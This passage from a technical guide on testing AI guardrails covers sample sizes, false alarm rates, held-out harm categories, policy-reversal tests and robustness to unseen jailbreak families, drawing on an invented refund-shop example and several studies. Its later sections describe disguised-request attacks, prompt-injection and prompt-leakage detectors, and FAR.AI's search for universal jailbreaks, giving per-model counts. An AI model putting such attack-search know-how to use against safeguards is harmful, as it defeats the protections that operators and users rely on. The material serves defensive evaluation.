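| 10% (misses, each unseen kind of harm) | 36 | 240 |
| 5% (misses, long harmful runs) | 72 | 500 |
| 2% (misses, known kinds of harm) | 183 | 1,280 |
| 1% (false alarms) | 368 | 2,590 |

The minimum of 36 cases is a poor choice. A guardrail that misses 5% of an unseen kind of harm is well within the 10% limit, but it has only about a 16% chance of catching all 36. With the larger samples, ten unseen kinds of harm need 2,400 cases in total, and a guardrail with an 80% chance of passing on each kind has only an 11% chance of passing on all ten. To have a good chance of passing on all ten, the shop would need still more cases or a better guardrail. False alarms are easier to test because the shop has 10,000 acceptable conversations every week.

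### Variants of the same goal

All of these numbers assume independent cases. Testers often write 30 harmful goals, reword each one ten times, and report 300 cases. But if a guardrail recognises a request for a refund on someone else's order, it will probably recognise most rewordings of that request. The extra versions add much less information than new goals would.

A common adjustment divides the number of cases by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of variants per goal and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten variants per goal and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 cases are equivalent to about 55 independent cases. If none of them fails, the upper bound is 5.3% instead of 1%. If the variants always succeed or fail together, the 300 cases are equivalent to 30 and the bound is 9.5%. Testers cannot estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, so the cautious choice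 is to count each goal as one case.

*AI Security Leaderboard* applies a similar discount to attacks. It measures how many techniques each pair of attacks shares, and counts ten equally successful attacks that share half their techniques as about 1.8 distinct ones. Shared techniques only roughly predict shared results, but any discount is better than counting near-copies in full.

The MLCommons benchmark has 24 requests for each type of harm. Without attacks, the eight models tested gave harmful responses to violent-crime requests in 3 of 192 cases (1.56%). All 192 responses came from the same 24 requests, so the rate is weak evidence about other violent-crime requests. Maple and colleagues plan to enlarge this part of the benchmark. When a test has failures, testers can get a fairer confidence interval by repeatedly resampling whole goals, with all their variants, instead of individual cases.

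### When harm is rare

A guardrail that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones sounds accurate. Suppose it screens 100,000 requests, of which one in 1,000 is harmful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags (about 9%) are correct. The guardrail is working as designed, but harmless requests are so common that 1% of them far outnumber the harmful ones. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

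The same guardrail would look much better at the refund shop, where about 500 people a week attempt an improper refund alongside 10,000 acceptable conversations. It would catch 475 of those attempts and raise 100 false alarms, so 83% of its flags would be correct. The share of correct flags therefore depends as much on the traffic as on the guardrail. It will be higher still on a test set that is half harmful, so testers should recalculate it for the expected proportion of harmful requests.

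When harm is rare, misses are also hard to find in live traffic. In the table, the five missed requests are among almost 99,000 that the guardrail let through. Someone who reviewed 1,000 of those at random would most likely find none. Live traffic is a good source of harmless cases for measuring false alarms, but testers usually need to collect or write harmful cases to measure misses.

### Comparing guardrails at the same false alarm rate

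Lowering a guardrail's threshold reduces misses but raises false alarms, so a fair comparison requires setting both guardrails to the same false alarm rate on the same harmless cases and then counting misses. That rate should be one the operator can accept, because which guardrail misses fewer harmful cases can depend on the rate.

It did in Akinrele and Gowda's study of prompt-injection detectors. On the test set whose harmless prompts resemble attacks, two detectors had these average miss rates over three training runs:

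| False alarm rate | Word-based model | DeBERTa, a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77% | 65% |
| 5% | 46% | 40% |
| 10% | 25% | 36% |

DeBERTa did better than the word-based model at 1% but worse at 10%. This ranking is uncertain because DeBERTa's results varied widely between training runs. The overall F1 score alone would not have shown this uncertainty, because the word-based model was clearly ahead, with 0.81 against 0.73.

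The choice of harmless cases matters just as much. Akinrele and Gowda also tested LLM Guard, an existing tool that scans prompts for injection attacks. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 33% of attacks in a conventional test set but only 0.3% in the set with deceptive harmless prompts. Keeping false alarms to 5% in that set required a threshold so high that almost every attack got through.

These results are optimistic in one respect, because they use a threshold chosen separately for each test set to give the stated false alarm rate. In live use, a threshold that gave 1% false alarms in testing may give far more if new harmless messages look more like attacks than those in the test set did.

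Akinrele and Gowda fixed thresholds in advance for some of their measures. On the conventional set, a neural network called RoBERTa ranked a random attack above a random harmless prompt 84% of the time, compared with 80% for a simpler model. But with the fixed thresholds, RoBERTa classified 68% of prompts correctly, compared with 72% for the simpler model. The most likely explanation is that RoBERTa's threshold was wrong for the new data. The evidence for this is indirect, because they do not report how many false alarms the fixed thresholds produced.

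The small number of harmless prompts adds to the problem. The study used only 41 to choose its thresholds and had 40 in its test set of familiar data. Samples this small can't be used to set or check a 1% false alarm rate, because one false alarm in 40 is already 2.5%, and zero false alarms is still consistent with a true rate of about 7%.

The refund shop can do much better by taking 5,000 acceptable conversations from recent traffic and choosing thresholds at which the guardrails together block or hold 25 of them. That is 0.5%, which leaves some room below the 1% limit. The shop should then fix the thresholds and count false alarms in about 2,600 conversations from a later week, preferably a busy one, because customers chasing late parcels may write very differently from those in the original sample.

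## Testing on kinds of harm the guardrail was not built for

The refund shop wants its guardrails to miss at most 10% of cases in each kind of harm absent from their training. To test this, it first has to decide what makes a harm new. There are at least four possibilities, and each needs its own procedure:

| What is new | Example at the refund shop | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| A category of harm | People use the agent to find strangers' addresses, but the guardrail has only learned about refund fraud. | Hide the category from the guardrail during training, then test on it. |
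| A written policy | The shop takes over another retailer, which has its own rules on returns. | Supply the unfamiliar policy at run time, with cases that people have labelled under it. |
| A professional domain | The shop uses the same guardrail for an agent that answers staff questions about employment. | Collect the domain's official rules and have practitioners write or check cases for each one. |
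| A boundary within a known category | The shop shortens its return window from 30 days to 14. | Keep the cases, change the rule, and score the cases whose correct verdict has changed separately from the rest. |

New wording for a harm the guardrail was built to catch is a separate problem, because only the attack changes and the policy and labels stay the same.

The four often overlap. For example, a new domain usually brings a new policy. If a guardrail does badly after several changes at once, testers can't tell which change caused the failure, so they should make one change at a time where they can.

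### Leaving a category out of training

The most direct way to simulate a new harm is to leave a known one out of the guardrail's training data. This is usually called leave-one-category-out testing. Suppose the shop has six categories of harm for training its output guardrail. It leaves out one, giving out another customer's order details, and trains on the other five.

The first step is to remove the category from the training data. Testers need to delete everything with that label, then search the other categories for cases that include the same harm and delete those too. Some cases labelled as refund fraud, for example, will also contain a request for the address on the order, and if they stay in, the guardrail will still be trained on the harm under another label. Testers also need to check the data they use to set thresholds and any examples in the guardrail's instructions.

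Next, the shop retrains the guardrail from the same starting model with the same settings. A shop that bought its guardrail can't retrain it. It could look for a guardrail whose documented training data does not include the harm, but few developers document their data well enough for the shop to be sure. A safer option is to invent a rule that nobody could have trained on, such as one about a loyalty scheme that the shop has not launched yet.

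Even after retraining, the guardrail retains some information about the harm, because the language model it is built on will already have been trained on text about privacy breaches. The test is still valid, since the deployed guardrail will have the same background information, but the result may be too optimistic for a harm that nobody had written about when the language model was trained.

If the guardrail accepts a policy at run time, testers should run it with and without the new rule in the policy to see how much the rule helps.

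Finally, the test set should pair each harmful case with a harmless one on the same topic and in nearly the same words. Here, the agent sends the same delivery address to a stranger in one case and to the verified account holder in the other. Without these pairs, a guardrail that blocked every reply containing an address would look perfect.

Here are invented results for 240 such pairs:

| Guardrail | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases blocked |
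|---|---|---|
| Trained on all six categories, with the rule | 9 (3.8%) | 7 (2.9%) |
| Category left out, with the rule | 31 (12.9%) | 14 (5.8%) |
| Category left out, without the rule | 103 (42.9%) | 12 (5.0%) |

The written rule prevents most of the misses, but the remaining miss rate of 12.9% is still over the shop's 10% limit. That limit applies to all the layers together, so another guardrail might catch enough of the remaining cases to meet it. To find out, the shop would have to hide the category from every layer it trains, because a layer that had seen the harm would make the stack look better prepared for new harms than it is. The harmless cases are deliberately difficult, so the false alarm rates can't be compared with the shop's 1% limit for ordinary traffic.

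The shop should repeat the test for each of the other five categories and look at how much the miss rates vary. If they range from 4% to 45%, the average is a poor forecast of the miss rate on the next new harm. Even the highest of the six rates may be too optimistic, because all six are harms that somebody at the shop thought of.

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports a test of this kind on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts with 14 detailed risk categories. In three of four cases, a guardrail trained without certain topics did about as well on them as one trained on all topics. This is good evidence that guardrails learn something general about harmful requests. But the experiment measured whether the guardrail classified prompts on the unseen topics as unsafe, so a guardrail that had simply become more likely to block prompts in general would also do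 well. Related topics that stayed in the training data may also have helped.

*SAFEVISION* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an image guardrail designed to handle new categories of harm with less retraining. The operator adds the new category to the written policy and can supply worked examples in text. A test that includes this help measures how well the guardrail adapts after someone has noticed and described a new harm. The guardrail could perform much worse before then.

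Testers sometimes use data from a new source as a substitute for a new category of harm. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), every guardrail tested did worse on held-out sources, especially at naming the category of harm. But a new source can contain only familiar harms in a different style, so this kind of result is weak evidence of how guardrails perform on new categories.

### Giving the guardrail an unfamiliar policy

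A guardrail that reads its policy at run time should, in principle, need no retraining when the rules change. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) tests this with DynaBench, a set of 543 conversations, each with its own policy of between 1 and 91 rules. None of those rules appears in the accompanying training data. Many of the harms are commercial ones that ordinary safety categories leave out. The paper's example is Air Canada, which was held legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake.

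Guardrails with fixed categories did very badly on DynaBench. LlamaGuard 3 averaged an F1 score of 72.1 on six conventional safety benchmarks but scored only 13.1 on DynaBench, even though Hoover and colleagues gave it a custom category for policy violations. AllenAI's WildGuard fell from 80.0 to 20.9. DynaGuard-8B, which Hoover and colleagues trained on thousands of other policies, scored 73.1 on DynaBench, and GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model, scored 70.1.

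As a baseline for these F1 scores, a guardrail that flagged every conversation would score about 66, because 267 of the 543 conversations break their policy. Miss rates and false alarm rates are more useful, and can be calculated from newer results in *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026). DynaGuard-8B missed 31% of the violations and wrongly flagged 9% of the acceptable conversations. GPT-5.2, which is several versions behind GPT-6 Astra, missed 25% and also wrongly flagged 9%. Both miss rates are far above the refund shop's 10% limit.

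A guardrail may not use the policy it is given. Feng and colleagues also gave each policy to the largest version of Qwen3Guard, which kept its built-in safety categories and flagged six of the 267 violations.

Training on varied policies helps a lot. When Hoover and colleagues trained a small general model on conventional safety data, its DynaBench score rose from 26.7 to 33.3. Training it on DynaBench's own training policies raised the score to 75.4. The model can't have memorised the test rules, but it may have learned the style of the conversations as well as how to follow a policy.

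Results on AdaptiveSafety provide some evidence for this. Feng and colleagues built this test set of 1,000 cases mostly from records of agents at work. DynaGuard-8B was right on 80.1% of DynaBench but only 64.1% of AdaptiveSafety. AdaGuard-8B, which Feng and colleagues trained for the AdaptiveSafety task, scored 89.5% on AdaptiveSafety and 76.8% on DynaBench. Each guardrail beat the other on its own developers' benchmark. The change from chats to agent records accounts for some of the difference, but a buyer should give more weight to tests that the guardrail's developer did not build.

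Small differences on DynaBench are not reliable. People checked 25 of the test labels and agreed with 24, so the true share of correct labels could be as low as 80% (Wilson interval).

Sending cases to staff when the guardrail is unsure about an unfamiliar policy only works if its confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on unfamiliar policies and formats, and compared their confidence with their accuracy. For every public guardrail, the average gap was more than 30 percentage points on at least one of the three benchmarks. Testers should therefore check whether the cases a guardrail gets wrong are ones it would have sent to staff.

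*Training under one policy, testing under another.* Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, ran a more controlled experiment with a benchmark called SafeEditBench. They used an image editor to make a safe version of each unsafe image, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled the 62 pairs under five policies. Policy 1 allows every image, while policy 5 bans 59% of them, including ordinary affection between couples. Piao and colleagues fine-tuned a general vision-language model, which takes both images and text, under one policy at a time and tested it under all five:

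| Trained under | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Policy 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Policy 5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |

The scores are accuracy for policy 1, which has no unsafe images, and F1 for the others.

The model trained under policy 1 failed completely, calling every image safe. This is unsurprising, since "safe" was the correct answer throughout its training. Training on policy 5 lowered the score by seven points under policy 1, or about eight images, and by one point under policy 2. Piao and colleagues describe these drops as severe, which overstates the effect because the original model was already poor under both policies. More worryingly, training on policy 4, which is close to mainstream norms, lowered the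 score under the stricter policy 5 by 12 points. A guardrail can therefore lose some of its ability to apply another policy even when its training rules are ordinary.

A test of an unfamiliar policy should include some rules that are stricter than the usual norms and some that are more lenient. If every rule matches those norms, a guardrail can score well without using the policy. DynaBench includes cases where the policy bans language that most guardrails allow, and others where it permits language they often flag, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting.

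### Moving to another profession

A guardrail for an employment agent has to recognise harms such as discriminatory hiring advice, which may contain no offensive language at all. Writing good tests for this takes knowledge of the profession. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, started from official documents. They gathered more than 150 policies from eight domains, including finance, law, education and code generation, and extracted over 1,000 rules. Language models then wrote examples that break each rule and harmless partners on the same topics. (The PolyGuard guardrail in Qwen's comparison is a different project.)

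Kang and colleagues tested 19 guardrails. These are the F1 scores for four of them in five areas:

| Guardrail | Social media messaging | EU AI Act | Finance | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 4 | 62.1 | 5.3 | 58.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 56.6 | 86.5 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 | 67.9 | 90.4 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| Azure Content Safety | 20.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

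A team that tested LlamaGuard 4 only on cybersecurity would have no warning of how it does on the EU AI Act. A guardrail can score low on such tests and still be good at its intended job. Azure Content Safety, for example, is a general content filter, and financial misconduct may be outside its policy. A bank that needs to detect financial misconduct still couldn't rely on it.

The scores also vary widely within a domain. For content rules on Instagram, the guardrails' average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Variation like this is why the shop's limit applies to each kind of harm separately.

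As with DynaBench, the F1 scores can mislead, because half of POLY-GUARD's examples are unsafe and a guardrail that blocked everything would score 66.7. For code generation, the highest score among the 19 guardrails was only 64.0. The small version of LlamaGuard 3 had a higher average F1 than the large one (48.5 against 42.3), which Kang and colleagues treat as evidence that larger guardrails are not always better. But the small version scored higher because it flagged more text. Only about half of its flags were correct in each domain, which random flagging would also achieve, so it showed almost no ability to tell harmful text from harmless text.

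Adding new categories to a guardrail can also make it worse at old ones. Across four generations of LlamaGuard, the average F1 for Instagram's rules rose from 0.294 to 0.605, and F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But F1 for hate speech peaked at 0.777 in the third generation and fell to 0.734 in the fourth. Developers should rerun a guardrail's old tests whenever they extend it to a new domain.

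POLY-GUARD's main weakness is that language models wrote its cases, so the cases may miss misconduct that an experienced compliance officer would recognise. Most of its policies also come from Western institutions or global platforms. For its employment agent, the shop could start with POLY-GUARD's human resources rules, but it should ask its own HR staff to write some of the cases and check the rest. Any hand-written rules in the guardrails need particular attention, because rules that match the names of tools or commands in one domain may match nothing in another.

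### Moving a boundary within a familiar category

Two guardrails can both cover hate speech and still disagree about where it begins. Qwen argues that existing guardrails and public test sets often have conflicting labels because they apply different policies. In its comparison, WildGuard scored 89.4 on the Aegis prompt set and 72.1 on OpenAI's moderation set, while Google's ShieldGemma-9B scored 70.3 and 82.1. Qwen3Guard's strict mode also did better than its loose mode on Aegis, while the loose mode did better on OpenAI's set. This is most likely because Aegis counts more borderline text as unsafe than OpenAI's set does. Neither WildGuard nor ShieldGemma-9B is better in general, so the right choice depends on which set is closer to the buyer's own policy.

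The boundary a guardrail learns also depends on the mix of safe and unsafe examples in its training data. Qwen found that doubling the proportion of safe examples made a guardrail more permissive about borderline text. It used this effect by training models on different mixes and labelling text "controversial" if they classified it differently.

A guardrail may score poorly on a public benchmark because the benchmark's labels follow a different policy from the one the testers want to enforce. To check, testers should have people relabel a sample of the guardrail's apparent errors under their own policy. If most of the errors disappear, the poor score was mainly due to the difference in policy.

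When an operator moves a boundary on purpose, most verdicts should stay the same. Suppose the shop has 1,000 test cases, and shortening the return window changes the correct verdict in 40 of them. A guardrail that ignores the new rule but gets everything else right will still score 96%. Testers should therefore score the affected cases separately and keep unaffected ones as controls. At the shop, the affected cases would be returns between day 15 and day 30, and the controls would include returns on day 10 and day 40.

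Changes in the guardrail's score can be informative even when its verdict stays the same. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) added an exemption for reclaimed slurs to ShieldGemma's hate speech policy, then measured how much the guardrail's estimated probability of a violation changed. It reported the results separately for uses that people had judged reclaimed and uses they had judged derogatory. A guardrail that applies the exemption correctly should lower its score for reclaimed uses but not for derogatory ones. If both scores fall by the same amount, the new text has only made the guardrail more lenient, which the operator could have done by raising the threshold.

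### Reversing a rule while keeping the case fixed

Most policies ban many of the same things, so a guardrail can appear to follow a policy when it is relying on categories it learned in training. Testers can expose this by keeping the case the same and reversing the rule, so that the correct verdict changes from block to allow or from allow to block. A guardrail that relies on learned categories will give the same answer both times.

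A gift recipient might ask the refund shop's agent when the gift will arrive. The current policy lets only the account holder see order details, so the guardrail should block an answer. The reversed policy lets gift recipients see the delivery date, so the guardrail should allow the same answer. Testers have to check that no other rule still forbids the answer, because otherwise blocking it would be correct under both policies.

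The simplest score counts a pair only if both verdicts are right:

**pair score = pairs with both verdicts right ÷ all pairs**

A guardrail that ignores the policy scores 0%, because it can get only one side of each pair right. One that guesses at random scores 25% on average. Both would score 50% on ordinary accuracy.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on images in *PolicyShiftGuard*. Their benchmark combines 265 images with 28 policies, so the same image may be acceptable in medical education and banned on a family site. They average the pair score over groups that share an image and a type of risk. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised image guardrail, had an F1 of 59.2 but a pair score of 3.2%. Guessing would score far higher, so the model must have given the same verdict under both policies most of the time. General models did better, with GPT-5.4 scoring 45.5% and Gemini 3 Flash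 50.6%.

Song and colleagues also trained a guardrail on matched pairs of policies, and it reached a pair score of 72.1%. People were right on about 89% of single cases, which would give a pair score of about 79% if their errors were independent. Training on reversals helps, but the trained guardrail's accuracy on single cases fell from 86.3% on familiar types of policy to 69.9% on policies held out of its training. Gemini, without special training, was right on 78.3% of the held-out cases.

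Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, found a similar weakness in text guardrails by deleting rules. When they removed the whole policy, the tested models flagged very little, which suggests that the policy had an effect. They then took unsafe cases and removed only the rules that each case broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B gave that verdict only 36% of the time. In many cases it apparently reacted to the presence of a policy and to suspicious content, without connecting the two.

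Qwen3-4B, a general model with no guardrail training, gave the correct verdict 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned before answering. This doesn't prove that it follows policies better than DynaGuard-8B, because it may already have been calling many of the cases safe. Its F1 with the full policy was only 26.9 without reasoning. Requiring both verdicts to be correct avoids this problem.

Testers should include rule edits that reverse the correct verdict in each direction, along with edits that leave it unchanged. *SingGuard* (2026) lists several ways to edit a rule, such as adding an exemption, changing the evidence or intent that a violation requires, or giving one rule priority over another. After relabelling, some of its cases change from safe to unsafe, some change from unsafe to safe, and others stay safe or stay unsafe. Without the unchanged cases, a guardrail could do well by reversing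 its verdict whenever it detected an edit.

Shuffling the rules is another useful control because it doesn't change their meaning. When Li and colleagues did this, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. Testers can also keep the policy and change a fact in the case, as Feng and colleagues did for some of AdaptiveSafety. In the shop example, the person asking about the gift could become the verified account holder. A guardrail that passes the reversal test but fails this one responds to changes in the rules and not to changes in the facts.

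The pattern of failures helps explain what has gone wrong. Suppose the shop runs 200 reversed pairs. The guardrail gets both verdicts right in 118, blocks both versions in 61, allows both in 17, and gets both wrong in four. Its ordinary accuracy is 78.5%, but its pair score is only 59%. The 61 pairs in which it blocks both versions are the main problem, because they suggest that the guardrail has learned to treat any request about someone else's order as harmful. Adding an exemption to the policy will often have no effect on this guardrail, and the shop may not notice until customers complain.

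Guardrails that read the policy therefore have a large advantage over those with fixed categories when rules change, but the ones in these studies still ignored or misapplied too many rules for an operator to edit a policy and assume the guardrail will follow the new version. The shop should run a reversal test on every rule it expects to change. If the guardrail fails on a rule, the shop can retrain it with matched pairs or take that decision away from the language model. A return window, for example, is easy to enforce in ordinary code, which can compare the delivery date with today's date and will apply a change from 30 days to 14 immediately.

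## Testing against forms of attack the guardrail has not seen

A guardrail can reliably catch a harmful request made in plain words but miss the same request when it is presented differently. At the refund shop, the input guardrail may block almost every plain request for a refund on another customer's order but let the request through once an attacker disguises it, which would show that the guardrail depends on how a request looks.

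Testers can measure this dependence by sending each request in a plain and a disguised form, running a large sample of fixed attacks, or letting an attacker adjust to the guardrail. Each method usually requires more resources than the one before it and comes closer to what a determined attacker would do.

### Pairing plain and disguised requests

In a paired test, testers send a harmful request in plain words, apply an attack that leaves its goal unchanged, and send it again under the same settings. MLCommons calls the difference the resilience gap:

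**resilience gap = safe-response rate before the attack − safe-response rate under attack**

Each request serves as its own control, so the gap can't be due to one set of requests being more dangerous than the other.

For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues measured the gap on eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. They tested the models without separate guardrails, using 264 requests, and reported results for 11 attacks. Under attack, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap varied widely between models. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller ones, which implies an average of about zero for the five larger ones. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

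A negative gap could mean that the model recognised the harm despite the disguise, but other possible explanations are less favourable. The model may not have understood the disguised request and so given a useless answer. It may have refused because the request looked like an attack, regardless of what it asked for. The judge may have failed to recognise harm in an oddly formatted response. The gap could also be due to chance, because a baseline of about 11% measured on 264 requests has a margin of error of roughly four points either way. MLCommons cannot yet tell which explanation is right for its three models.

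A simple control would help. If testers also disguise some harmless requests, the responses separate several of the possibilities:

| Response to disguised harmless requests | Likely reason for a negative gap |
|---|---|
| Answers them correctly | The model understands the disguise and recognises the harm underneath |
| Refuses them | The model reacts to the disguise itself |
| Gives irrelevant or garbled answers | The model does not understand the disguise |

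The same control works for guardrails. A guardrail can reasonably block a disguise regardless of its content if honest customers never write that way. If some do, blocking their messages is a false alarm, and the guardrail may still miss the same request in a disguise it does not recognise.

The unsafe-response rate on plain requests was a poor guide to the rate under attack. Requests about violent crime had the lowest baseline rate, 1.56%, but reached 16.67% under attack. Sexual content had the highest baseline, 20.31%, and fell to 17.67%. Testers should therefore report both rates along with the gap. A system that goes from 40% unsafe to 42% has a smaller gap than one that goes from 1% to 8%, but it is less safe both with and without an attack. These baselines are also not typical of harmful requests in general, because MLCommons kept only requests that at least two of 12 screening models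 had answered unsafely, and favoured those that most of the others had handled safely.

MLCommons chose each attack's settings by trying them on three development models, one of which was also among the eight models it tested. That model had also helped write the prompts for one attack. For both reasons, its gap may be too large. Anyone comparing guardrails on a fixed set of attacks should avoid using any of those guardrails to write or tune the attacks.

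To apply the design to a guardrail, testers count blocks instead of safe responses. Here are invented results for the shop's input guardrail on 300 pairs:

| | Blocks disguised version | Allows disguised version |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks plain version | 246 | 42 |
| Allows plain version | 6 | 6 |

The guardrail missed 12 plain requests (4%) and 48 disguised ones (16%), a gap of 12 percentage points (95% interval about 8 to 16, calculated from the pairs in which the verdict changed). The shop should read the 42 requests that got through only when disguised, since the disguise caused those failures. The guardrail missed another six in both forms, and better protection against disguises won't fix those.

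### Public prompts and new prompts

Pairing needs attacks that are new to the guardrail, and public collections may not provide them. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

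Scores on the two sets are not directly comparable, because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the new ones. A guardrail that allows almost everything is correct on most harmless prompts, which raises its score much more on the public set than on the new one. This accounts for nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's apparent fall from 51.1% to 24.8%. Its overall results imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and about 19% of the harmful new ones. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard did perform worse on the new set, catching about 30% of the harmful prompts, down from about 91% on the public set.

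A small drop in accuracy on new attacks doesn't make a guardrail a good choice if it was poor to begin with. Young is therefore mistaken to suggest that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be a better choice against new attacks because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. It caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets, but it also flagged 34% of the harmless ones. It was only about 1.4 times as likely to flag a new attack as a harmless prompt, while Qwen3Guard was about three times as likely.

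The new prompts also have limits. Young wrote them to test particular styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed, and there are only 145, so the margin of error is about eight points. Some of the labels are also debatable. One prompt asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, a question many policies would allow. In another, a bereaved customer asks for a refund after the return period. Granting it would break the shop's policy, but there is no reason for a general safety guardrail such as Qwen3Guard to block the request. Some of the errors therefore reflect differences in policy rather than failures to detect disguised attacks.

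Young also found that two guardrails sometimes answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict, one of them in 13.6% of its responses. The more practical danger here is that the software finds no verdict and lets the request through. Young focuses mainly on the danger that the guardrail will produce harmful text, but in most systems the user would never see that text. Testers should find out what the deployed system does when a verdict is missing and score those responses accordingly.

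Young offers two possible explanations for Qwen3Guard's fall in performance. One is contamination, meaning that the training data contained the public test prompts or near copies of them. The other is overfitting, meaning that the guardrail learned features of the public collections that do not carry over to other attacks. Young acknowledges that the study cannot separate the two.

Overfitting can cause a large drop even without contamination. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts. Tested in the usual way, on unused prompts from the same datasets, one probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the figure fell to 91.2%. Ranking errors rose about 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%.

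The probes had learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. This was often enough to get the right answer, because six of the datasets contained only harmful prompts and five only harmless ones. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's source 96.6% of the time. Fomin tried several standard remedies, including reweighting the training examples, but none closed the gap.

Young's results can be explained without contamination, though it may still have contributed to Qwen3Guard's fall. Testers could distinguish contamination from overfitting by writing two fresh sets of prompts, one in the style of a public collection and one in a different style. If the guardrail catches the public prompts but misses fresh ones in the same style, it has probably memorised the collection. If it catches both of those and misses only the prompts in the different style, overfitting is more likely.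 All three sets need labels under the same policy, or the comparison will have the same problem as Young's.

### Holding out families of attack

Testers who can retrain a guardrail can also leave out a whole family of attacks, just as they would leave out a category of harm. The result depends heavily on how different the families are. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. Whichever of four attack families was left out of training, the detector caught at least 99.9% of that family's attacks, with no false alarms on about 1,000 harmless prompts. This is an excellent result, but all four families have the same goal, so the held-out attacks probably had a lot in common with the training ones. The result is therefore not a good reason to expect the same from a guardrail that has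 to cover many kinds of misuse.

Results also need to be reported separately for each family of attack. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, using four models and 12 families of attack. Some detectors ranked attacks above harmless prompts very well overall but still missed most attacks in a particular family when set to a low false alarm rate. An attacker needs only one family that works, so an average over all 12 can be badly misleading.

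Thresholds were also a problem. Tehabsim and colleagues set them to give 5% false alarms on a tidy collection of instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. One detector flagged 12% to 27% of the harmless prompts, depending on the model. Its high detection rate at those thresholds came partly from flagging so many prompts. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a stricter procedure that avoids this. Testers remove duplicates across datasets, fix a single threshold at a low false alarm rate, and keep it for every held-out dataset.

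Some detectors compare a prompt with a bank of reference examples. Tehabsim and colleagues found that improving such a detector's coverage of one attack family could reduce its coverage of others, so a developer who adds examples of a new attack should retest all the old families. Tehabsim and colleagues also noticed that every prompt in one published attack set carried the same underlying request. A detector could have done well on that set by recognising the request, so they built a replacement set with 850 different requests.

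### Sampling from a large space of attacks

A single attack method usually has settings that affect which requests get through. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tried 36 settings of one method on 100 harmful requests. Against Mistral-7B, a small open model, the best setting succeeded on 81% of the requests, and the average across settings was 16%. Every request got through under at least one of the 36 settings.

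All three figures are useful because each represents a different attacker. The best setting's success rate represents one who already knows what works, the average represents one who picks a setting blindly, and the combined figure, which the paper calls union coverage, represents one who tries everything. Judge errors affect union coverage most because they build up over repeated attempts. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting succeeded on 17% of requests and the union was 43%. But a judge that wrongly flagged just 1.5% of safe responses could produce a union almost that high even if no attack worked.

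For *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI collected 67 attack components that combine into more than 100 million different attacks. It adapted most of the components from public sources instead of copying them, because developers often patch the exact prompts that circulate online. It then drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, put together another 500. All of these attacks were static, meaning that none changed in response to what the model said, though some included a scripted follow-up message.

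Running every combination on all 360 harmful requests would have been very expensive, so FAR.AI tested in three stages. It first tried each combination on eight requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If a combination succeeded on at least half of the requests in a domain, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new ones from that domain. If it succeeded on half of those, FAR.AI tried it on the domain's full set of 72. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

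These are the results for the four newest models in the July 2026 test:

| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among 500 expert-guided ones | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Estimated to be above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Estimated to be above $14,200 |

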